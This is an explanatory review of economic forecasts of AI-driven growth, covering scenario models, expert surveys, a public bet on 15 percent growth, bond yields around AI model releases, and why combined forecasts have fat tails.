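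Most inputs also change together from one scenario to the next, so the scenarios leave out mixed outcomes. The extreme values for AI's reach, adoption and productivity gain are 2.5, 3 and 2.7 times the modest ones, which together make the direct TFP gain 20 times as large. If AI became as capable and productive as in the extreme scenario but firms adopted it as slowly as in the modest one, the gain would be about 5 percent instead of 14. That combination should have its own scenario, because most firms use AI only lightly today.

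Korinek and colleagues also modelled a mixture that was worse for workers. It combined the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's rate of replacement and slow job searches, and assumed that capital was hard to expand. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. The main scenarios suggest that workers as a group are no worse off, but this case shows that a fairly ordinary boom could leave them poorer.

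Most of the studies also leave out feedback that could push the economy further in either direction. In Korinek and colleagues' model, people who lose their jobs do not cause further layoffs by spending less. Oxford Economics' *AI macroeconomic impact modelling* does include weaker household spending in its Disruption scenario. It puts world growth in the 2030s at 2.8 percent a year in Disruption, about 3 percent in Breakthrough, 2.4 percent in the central case and 2.2 percent in Disappointment. Disruption's loss of about 0.2 points a year relative to Breakthrough is small, but the scenario has only modest productivity gains. The fall in spending could be much larger if nearly one in five cognitive workers were unemployed.

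Korinek and colleagues also omit financial crises, political opposition to AI and catastrophes, any of which could make the outcome worse than their modest scenario. Robots and faster AI research could push growth above their extreme scenario. The range of possible outcomes is therefore probably wider than the published one, though omissions do not always narrow a range. The default growth rate in *GATE*, for example, is implausibly high largely because its planner faces none of the doubts and delays that real investors face.

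## Expert surveys, bets and market prices

Scenario studies describe what would follow from different kinds of AI, but most don't estimate how likely each scenario is. Economists have looked for those probabilities in expert surveys, and in bets and bond prices, where people who misjudge the future lose money.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026): 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and many of the co-authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the institute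 paid them.

Each respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
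- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The descriptions covered AI's abilities but not how widely firms would use them. Since AI agents in late 2026 often finish programming jobs that take a day or more, the slow scenario already nearly describes the present, at least in software.

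The average economist gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. Respondents then forecast growth with all their uncertainty about AI included (the unconditional forecast) and also assuming each scenario in turn. The table shows the median forecasts for average real GDP growth, with company staff and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

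| Group | Unconditional, 2025–29 | Unconditional, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth was about half a point higher than most institutions' forecasts for the near term, and about a point higher for the long term. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and other institutions for 2025 to 2029, and eight of them were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. For the late 2040s, the two available official forecasts were 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

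Even so, they expected AI that could outdo people at most tasks to add little to growth. Their forecast for rapid progress implies an economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than their unconditional forecast does. They mainly cited the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity, but also an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Other parts of their forecast changed more under rapid progress. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent.

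Respondents also gave a 10th and a 90th percentile, meaning they saw a 10 percent chance of growth below the first figure and a 10 percent chance of growth above the second. For 2025 to 2029, the economists' median answers were 1.0 and 4.0 percent unconditionally, and 1.2 and 5.5 percent with rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the rapid-progress range widened to 1.0 to 7.0 percent, with nearly all of the increase at the upper end. The typical economist thought that very capable AI makes a boom more likely but does little to rule out two decades of poor growth.

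These ranges describe a typical respondent, so they leave out much of the disagreement between respondents. To include it, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's three percentiles and averaged the curves. In the economists' combined forecast, the chance of growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s is 0.9 percent unconditionally and 5 percent with rapid progress. For AI experts, the figures are 1.4 and 10.4 percent. The economists also put the chance that the economy shrinks over those five years at 7.2 percent, or 4.4 percent with rapid progress.

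The tail probabilities are the least reliable numbers in the survey. Respondents did not state them directly, and a bell curve fitted to a person's 90th percentile may misrepresent what they believe about the 99th. The survey pages also displayed past growth prominently, which may have drawn answers towards it.

The sample also has weaknesses. The team invited 4,866 experts, but fewer than 150 completed the survey. The 69 economists who completed it were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the team's list of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts, but it cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as a strong interest in AI.

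Economists and the public made similar forecasts but wanted different policies. Seventy-two percent of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14 percent favoured a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57 percent of the public.

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panels of prominent economists in the United States and Europe whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. According to the center's *AI and Growth*, 46 percent of the US panel agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The European figures were similar, at 44, 50 and 6 percent.

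The question left "substantial" undefined, so agreement could mean a small gain. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought AI would more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Acemoglu disagreed, because the applications that could bring large gains do not exist yet and complex organisations would take time to adopt them. Kenneth Judd of Stanford commented that he expected the variance of GDP per person to rise as well, which could lead governments to adopt policies that slow progress.

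### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Forecasters could disagree about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated the two by dividing the total variance of the economists' combined forecast into four parts. Some of the variance comes from not knowing which AI scenario will occur, and some from not knowing how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Each of these has a part that reflects one economist's own uncertainty and a part that reflects differences between economists. For growth in 2025 to 2029, the shares are:

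| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given AI scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which AI scenario occurs | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is in the first column, so economists are far more uncertain about their own forecasts than they disagree with one another. Nearly all the disagreement, shown in the second column, is about how a given kind of AI would affect the economy. The result for the late 2040s is almost the same.

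The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. This disagreement contributes little to the variance in their forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A 13-point difference in its probability therefore changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts for growth if rapid progress does occur differ far more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

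The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so people who disagree only about which of the two is likelier appear to disagree about economics. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. Respondents could also picture different machines from the same description. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but respondents' written explanations suggested that most pictured something similar.

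The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, and Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), he collected 14 published forecasts and expressed each as extra growth per year. Twelve range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points to 2.8 points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's paper, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's *GATE* model. The 10 to 15 percent growth suggested by Dario Amodei of Anthropic would fall in the gap between 2.8 and 18.

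Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reach their forecast of 2.8 points by adding a level effect and a growth effect. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that these workers account for 60 percent of output, which raises total output by 18 percent over ten years, or 1.8 points a year. Faster innovation then adds a lasting 1 point. The two highest forecasts depend on the much stronger assumption that machines can eventually do every task. *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

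Cunningham's reading fits these 14 forecasts well, because the large gap is between models in which AI helps with some work and models in which it can do all of it. Karger and colleagues asked the narrower question of why economists still disagreed when AI's abilities were held roughly constant, and most of those economists differed by a few percentage points at most. Even AI experts, told to assume rapid progress, forecast only 5.3 percent growth in the late 2040s. Developers who predict much faster growth may have in mind AI well beyond the rapid scenario, a possibility Karger and colleagues accept, or they may expect the economy to respond in a way that few economists expect.

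### Newer forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts of AI's abilities have changed a lot since the survey closed. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

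Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. The definitions differ from those in the survey, whose rapid scenario also requires capable robots. But Erdil, a fairly cautious AI researcher, now gives a more extreme event higher odds by an earlier date than the economists gave rapid progress.

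Expecting faster AI progress would not by itself change the economists' growth forecasts much. Their median forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as their unconditional median. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and cut the other two in proportion, the average would rise only to 2.8 percent. Karger and colleagues found that a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress higher odds than the main sample did but made similar economic forecasts.

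Some forecasters expect more growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon forecasts growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if the United States avoids a recession. He expects a second investment boom as firms build the robots, driverless vehicles and digital services that better AI makes possible. His forecast is still far below the growth rates that would decide the best-known bet on AI.

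### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 Benjamin Moll backed his doubts about double-digit growth with a public bet. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a downturn cannot decide the bet. For example, a 25 percent rise after a 20 percent fall would only return GDP per person to its earlier level.

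The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000. The totals are $60,000 and $240,000, so the odds are four to one. By November the bet had apparently grown. EconoTimes put Moll's possible loss at $80,000 and his possible gain at $20,000, and listed Patel as betting on fast growth and Robin Hanson as betting against it. Hanson took that side even though his own study of growth modes suggested that a far larger acceleration could come within a century.

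The threshold is very high. In the most extreme Anthropic Institute scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year before 2030. If the population grew by half a percent, GDP per person would rise by 14.8 percent, and the fast-growth side would narrowly lose.

Someone who bets $1 to win $4 breaks even if the chance of winning is 20 percent. These odds alone don't show that MacAskill's side thinks the chance is above 20 percent and Moll's side thinks it is below, because the winners on the fast-growth side would receive their money in a world where they were probably much richer already. If an extra dollar were worth only half as much to them by then, they would need a 33 percent chance of winning to break even. They might also bet for publicity or to support a public test of their views. Bets among a handful of volunteers also can't show what most people believe, and the same is true of older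 bets. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one in which Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet on whether world output or energy use would exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond markets involve far more people and money than a private bet, and the same reasoning about future wealth applies to them. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, while people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

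The simplest form of the argument is the equation

r = d + g/e

where

- r is the real interest rate, the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation
- d is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, because of impatience or because they may not live to see it
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person
- e is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change.

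With d at 1 percent and e at 1, consumption growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, would give a rate of 31 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 2 percent would add about two points to d, and so to the interest rate. We therefore could not infer from high rates whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe, but low rates would be evidence against both.

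If AI could make people either much richer or much poorer, this uncertainty may lead them to save more, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues include this effect in a longer version of the equation and acknowledge that it could outweigh the rise in rates from higher expected growth.

One test of whether interest rates follow growth expectations used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, together with surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. Nearly all of the data come from ordinary times, when forecasts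 changed by a point or less, so they are weak evidence of what rates would do if investors expected growth of 30 percent.

The evidence on extinction is less direct. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see, but neither measures the effect on a country's interest rates.

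Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares because too many different factors affect share prices. AI could make a company enormously profitable, but that company might have no listed shares, or the government might seize its profits. Extinction would make every share worthless. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits, so it can lower share prices even as profits rise.

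Chow and colleagues published the original version of the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* puts the real rate that investors expected in May 2026 for the five years starting in 2031 at about 2 percent. With d at 1 percent and e at 1 in the equation, that corresponds to consumption growth of only 1 percent a year.

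### Bond yields around AI model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates change when investors learn something about AI. In the July 2026 version of the study, they followed the yields on US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. A bond's yield is the return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures.

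Bond yields fell after good news about AI, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Both ordinary and inflation-linked yields fell. Yields should have risen if the news had made investors expect much faster growth.

Much else happened in those years, including a banking crisis days before the release of GPT-4. To see whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13 percent, too high to rule out chance. A stricter test, which allows for releases that cluster together, raises these figures to 8 and 15 percent.

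They then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The forecast arrival date of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 encouraging releases, and the changes around the other 13 could easily have been chance. This makes it more likely that AI caused the falls, although the groups are small.

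In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points. A 1.5-point fall in expected growth is most of the normal growth rate of rich countries, and it would have happened while AI was improving fast. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

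Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worth nothing to their owners after extinction, when money would be useless, or in a world of unlimited plenty, where it would be unnecessary. If only the odds of such outcomes had changed, the prices of the two kinds of bond would have moved in the same proportion. They did not, so investors must also have changed their minds about less extreme futures. Share prices were less informative, because neither the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, nor the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear pattern around the releases.

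### Why yields may not reveal growth expectations

**Inattentive traders.** Bond prices can reflect only what investors have thought about. Many investors may never have considered explosive growth, and those who have may see little profit in betting on it. They might have to bet against long-term bonds for years before being proved right, and would then collect their winnings when money mattered least, or collect nothing if AI caused extinction. The fall in yields around model releases suggests that investors pay some attention to AI, but not that they have correctly worked out its effect on growth.

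In the equation, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI instead makes the owners of risky assets richer, while people who hold safe bonds gain little or lose wages. Those savers worry more about the future and accept a lower return on safe assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Ricardo Caballero argues that if wealthy households receive most of the gains from an AI boom and save most of them, their extra savings also push rates down.

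Either model could explain why good news about AI lowers yields, but small changes in assumptions can reverse the prediction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), an earlier paper, models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives because wealth will determine their share of its benefits. In that model, interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

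New products can also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. If AI invents things people badly want, an extra dollar may remain valuable to them however rich they are, so they have no reason to stop saving. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* accepts this exception for growth but not for extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing.

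**Public debt.** US government bonds are not perfectly safe, so their yields include some compensation for the risk that the government cannot pay in full. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, offers a possible solution to the puzzle based on this risk. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the debt safer, so good news about AI could lower yields even while investors expected a boom. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against a US government default and found no clear fall around the releases, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

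Heavy government borrowing can also raise yields independently of AI, and other policies can lower them. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, thought higher tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were pushing rates down strongly. Inferring a growth forecast from the level of rates requires subtracting all these influences first, and economists disagree even about the direction of some of them.

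**Investment demand.** Borrowing to build data centres pushes interest rates up whether or not the data centres make a profit. A Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion over five years, and gives this spending as a reason for higher borrowing costs. Rates could therefore rise because a few companies are optimistic, even if most savers expect nothing unusual. Investment demand cannot explain why yields fell around model releases, since news that encouraged investment should have raised them.

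Even if none of these objections held, long-term bonds would provide little evidence about a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose that e is 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. In a boom that made people a hundred times richer, a bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to its owner. To a saver today, a 10 percent chance of such a boom before the bond matures is like a 10 percent chance that the bond never pays.

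| Chance of the boom before the bond matures | Rise in the ten-year real yield | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors saw a 50 percent chance of a boom within ten years, the ten-year yield would rise by almost seven percentage points, which would be impossible to miss. A 10 percent chance of a boom within 30 years would add only 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and tariffs, public debt or a wave of data centre construction could easily hide a change of that size. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but they do not reliably show whether investors put the chance at 2 percent or 10 percent.

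## Why the combined forecast has fat tails

Models, surveys and bond prices support several incompatible accounts of growth, and there are no agreed odds on which is right. A forecaster who takes more than one account seriously will give extreme outcomes far more probability than a bell curve would. The shape of the forecast depends on whether the forecaster is unsure which growth regime comes next, when growth might explode, or how widely growth can vary. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a source.

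### A mixture of growth regimes

Suppose that one of three growth rates will last for the next 25 years.

| Growth per year | Probability | Income after 25 years (today = 1) | Contribution to mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| 4% | 15% | 2.67 | 0.40 |
| 15% | 5% | 32.9 | 1.65 |
| All | 100% | | 3.36 |

Median income is 1.64 times today's, the same as a forecaster who ignored AI might predict. Mean income is 3.36 times today's, and half of it comes from the case with a 5 percent chance. The growth rate has a mean of 2.95 percent and a standard deviation of 2.85 percentage points. The mixture gives growth of 15 percent or more a 1 in 20 chance, compared with about 1 in 80,000 for a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

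This forecast is strongly skewed, but it has no fat tail in the strict sense, and replacing each of the three rates with a bell curve would not give it one. The example also leaves out bad outcomes. A forecaster could add a regime in which AI causes a lasting loss. This would make extremely low outcomes more likely in the same way, but would hardly change the mean.

A strictly fat tail requires uncertainty that a short list of regimes cannot capture.

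### An uncertain explosion date

In models of explosive growth, output after t years, relative to today, is

Y = (1 − t/T)^(−1/e)

where T is the number of years until output becomes infinite and e is the effect of scale on growth, which Roodman called B and estimated at 0.55.

If T is uncertain, output at a fixed date t has a power-law tail. Output exceeds some large multiple y when 1 − t/T is less than y^(−e), which means that T is less than t / (1 − y^(−e)). For large y, that limit is approximately t + t × y^(−e). An economy that has not yet exploded but has already grown more than y-fold must therefore be within t × y^(−e) years of its explosion. The chance of this is the length of that interval multiplied by f, the probability per year that the explosion comes at about that time. Adding the chance that the explosion has already happened gives

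P(Y > y) ≈ P(T ≤ t) + f × t × y^(−e).

The table applies this to output after 25 years, with e = 0.5 and a 1 percent chance per year of an explosion around that time. It leaves out the first term.

| Output after 25 years | Explosion must follow within | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times today's | 2.8 years | 2.8% |
| More than 10,000 times | 3 months | 0.25% |
| More than 1 million times | 9 days | 0.025% |

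Each hundredfold rise in the threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by only about ten. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the general mechanism, in which a negative power of a quantity that can pass through zero has a power-law tail. Here that quantity is the time left before the explosion. According to *Economic Networks* (2022), a power-law tail has an infinite mean if its exponent is 1 or less, so mean output is infinite for any e up to 1, even without the first term. The first term is the probability that output is infinite, so it does not shrink as y rises.

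In the simplest version of the model, today's growth rate and e determine T. With growth of 2 percent and e at 0.5, the explosion is 100 years away. An explosion within 25 years would need either a much larger e or a feedback loop that has not started yet, for example because people still do most research. If the loop's start date is uncertain, the coefficient of y^(−e) changes but the exponent does not, because the tail depends only on the period just before the explosion.

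*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) studies the timing of an explosion in AI software when improvements arrive at random moments. Without randomness, the explosion comes after about 17 months if e is 0.39 and software initially doubles about every four and a half months. If improvements of 10 percent each arrive at random, the standard deviation of the date is about 14 percent of the expected wait. That percentage stays the same as the explosion approaches, even for an observer who knows every parameter.

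Uncertainty about e has a larger effect. Suppose that e is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.78. The median wait is still 17 months, but values close to zero bring very long delays. The chance of waiting more than ten years is about 7 percent, and more than a century, 0.7 percent. Each tenfold rise in the wait divides the chance by ten, so the average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain and as likely as not to come within 17 months. Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The result matters for AI because estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, which makes values of e near zero plausible.

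### Growth with an unknown spread

Fat tails can also arise without any new regime or feedback loop. Suppose growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Forecasters have to estimate the width from past data and allow for error, so in effect they average over many bell curves, some narrow and some very wide. Under standard assumptions, the result is a fat-tailed Student-t distribution. Weitzman (2007) argued in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* that this kind of learning thickens the tails permanently. The width is uncertain in growth forecasting, as Müller, Stock and Watson found when they tried to estimate how much trend growth varies.

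Under a Student-t distribution for growth, expected future income is infinite. Let g be the change in the logarithm of income over the period, so that income is multiplied by exp(g). Expected income is proportional to the sum of exp(g) over all possible values of g, each weighted by its probability. For large g, the Student-t's probabilities fall like a power of g, while exp(g) rises faster than any power. Their product therefore grows without limit as g increases, which makes the sum infinite. More data raise the degrees of freedom, which thins the tail, but the sum remains infinite as long as the degrees of freedom are finite.

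Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, found a related problem for expected utility, the average satisfaction that economists use to compare risky choices. CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, which means that people dislike a gamble over a given percentage of their income equally at every income level. The usual formula is

utility = income^(1−a) / (1−a)

where a measures the aversion to risk. With a at 2, utility is −1 divided by income, so it falls towards minus infinity as income approaches zero. If the logarithm of income has a Student-t distribution, incomes near zero are common enough to make expected utility minus infinity. With a below 1, the upper tail makes it plus infinity. It is finite only when a is exactly 1, where utility is the logarithm of income, and even then the distribution needs more than one degree of freedom.

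Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011), in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty*, showed that whether expected utility is finite can depend on the formula for the tail. When they replaced the Student-t with a bell curve multiplied by a polynomial, which can also be skewed and give extra weight to extremes, expected utility was finite for every value of a. They added that data often cannot distinguish between distributions with such different consequences.

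### Why medians and means both mislead

The median of a mixture doesn't show whether the forecast includes an unlikely boom, while the mean depends mostly on the boom's probability. The table shows the three-regime example with different boom probabilities, keeping the chance of 4 percent growth at 15 percent.

| Chance of 15 percent growth | Median income after 25 years | Mean income | Boom's share of the mean |
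|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 1.79 | 0% |
| 1% | 1.64 | 2.11 | 16% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.36 | 49% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 4.92 | 67% |

Percentiles can also fail to show the boom. Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth. Someone who believed in the mixture with a 5 percent chance of a boom would have answered 2, 2 and 4 percent, and so would someone who gave the boom no chance. The researchers fitted bell curves to such answers, and the curves for these two people would have been identical.

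History cannot supply the missing probability either. If a new regime had a 5 percent chance of beginning in any 25 years, the probability of 145 years of steady US growth since 1880 would still have been 74 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it would have been about 2 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 50 percent chance, but almost no evidence on whether 5 percent is too high. It also comes from a period before machines could do research, so the odds may have changed.

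### How long a test would take

Suppose one forecaster gives a boom a 5 percent chance within 25 years and another gives it 1 percent. If no boom occurs, the second forecaster gave the actual outcome a 99 percent chance and the first gave it 95 percent, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.04. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 73 independent periods without a boom, or some 1,800 years. Studying many countries at once would not help much, because a technology that transformed one economy would soon reach the others.

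A single boom would favour the first forecaster by a factor of five. But it would not show that 5 percent was right, because it would favour a forecast of 50 percent even more.

Very different futures can have similar growth rates for decades before a boom, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, so early growth rates may not offer a quicker test. Ordinary fluctuations make the futures even harder to tell apart. The table compares steady growth of 2 percent with an economy that also starts at 2 percent but has an e of 0.5 and explodes after 100 years. The last column assumes that yearly growth varies around its trend by 2 percentage points, independently from year to year.

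| Years observed | Average growth, explosive path | Gap from steady growth | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 25 | 2.3% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

After 25 years the gap is still smaller than the typical error. It becomes clear only after about 50 years, halfway to the explosion.

Li and colleagues calculated how quickly a perfect observer could detect acceleration in AI software. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows both the initial pace and exactly how much each improvement would raise the pace if progress were accelerating. To limit both false alarms and missed explosions to 5 percent, the observer needs approximately

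3.2 / L^(2/3)

improvements, where L is the amount by which each one raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. With e at 0.39 and improvements of 10 percent each, L is 0.037 and the answer is about 29 improvements. They would take 11 of the 17 months before the explosion. If progress came in steps of 1 percent, the observer would need about 129 steps but could decide sooner, after roughly 40 percent of the time. Real observers know neither the initial pace nor the size of the effect, so they would need longer.

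### Growth-at-risk models

Central banks already use models that forecast more than an average. The best-known approach, growth-at-risk, comes from *Vulnerable Growth* by Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), who studied how the whole distribution of future US growth changes with current growth and financial conditions. They measured financial conditions with an index of 105 indicators from money, debt and share markets and the banking system.

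Adrian and colleagues used quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line through average outcomes. To estimate the 5th percentile, a quantile regression penalises a miss below the line 19 times as heavily as an equal miss above it, which places the line so that about 5 percent of outcomes fall below it. They estimated such lines for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of growth, one quarter and one year ahead. For each quarter, they then fitted a skewed Student-t distribution to the four estimates to produce a smooth forecast.

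When financial conditions worsened, the lower percentiles of forecast growth fell sharply while the upper ones barely moved. The forecast distribution was therefore skewed to the left in recessions and closer to symmetrical in expansions. A central bank that looked only at the average forecast would have underestimated the risk of a deep recession when financial conditions were poor.

These models do not solve the problem of AI forecasts. The data start in 1973 and contain no shift to a much higher growth rate, so the stable upper percentiles describe good years within the existing regime. The forecasts cover one year, and extensions to three years still fall far short of the horizon that matters for AI. Beyond the 95th percentile, the probabilities come from the skewed Student-t formula, not from observed outcomes. A different formula could match the same four percentiles and give a very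 different chance of 15 percent growth.

Economists dispute even the short-run forecasts. Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin and two colleagues re-examined the link between financial markets and recession risk, and Brookings' *When is Growth at Risk* quotes their conclusion that financial variables have "very limited predictive power". If economists cannot agree on how well these models predict recessions, which recur every decade or so, they can hardly rely on them to predict an event that has not happened since the Industrial Revolution.

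### Physical limits

Physical limits must cut off the upper tail somewhere, because output cannot be infinite, but this has little effect on the outcomes that matter to a planner. At 15 percent growth, the economy becomes 33 times as large in 25 years. Energy would not rule out such an expansion, because sunlight supplies thousands of times the energy humanity uses. Other limits, such as minerals or the time it takes to build factories, might constrain growth much sooner, but nobody has shown that they must do so before output has grown 33-fold.

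A physical limit on output makes the mean finite, but if the limit is distant, the mean depends mainly on a guess about how high physics allows output to go. Suppose a growth explosion has a 5 percent chance of happening within 25 years, and that output then stops at the limit. This case adds 5 times today's output to the mean if the limit is 100 times today's output, and 250 times if the limit is 5,000 times today's output.

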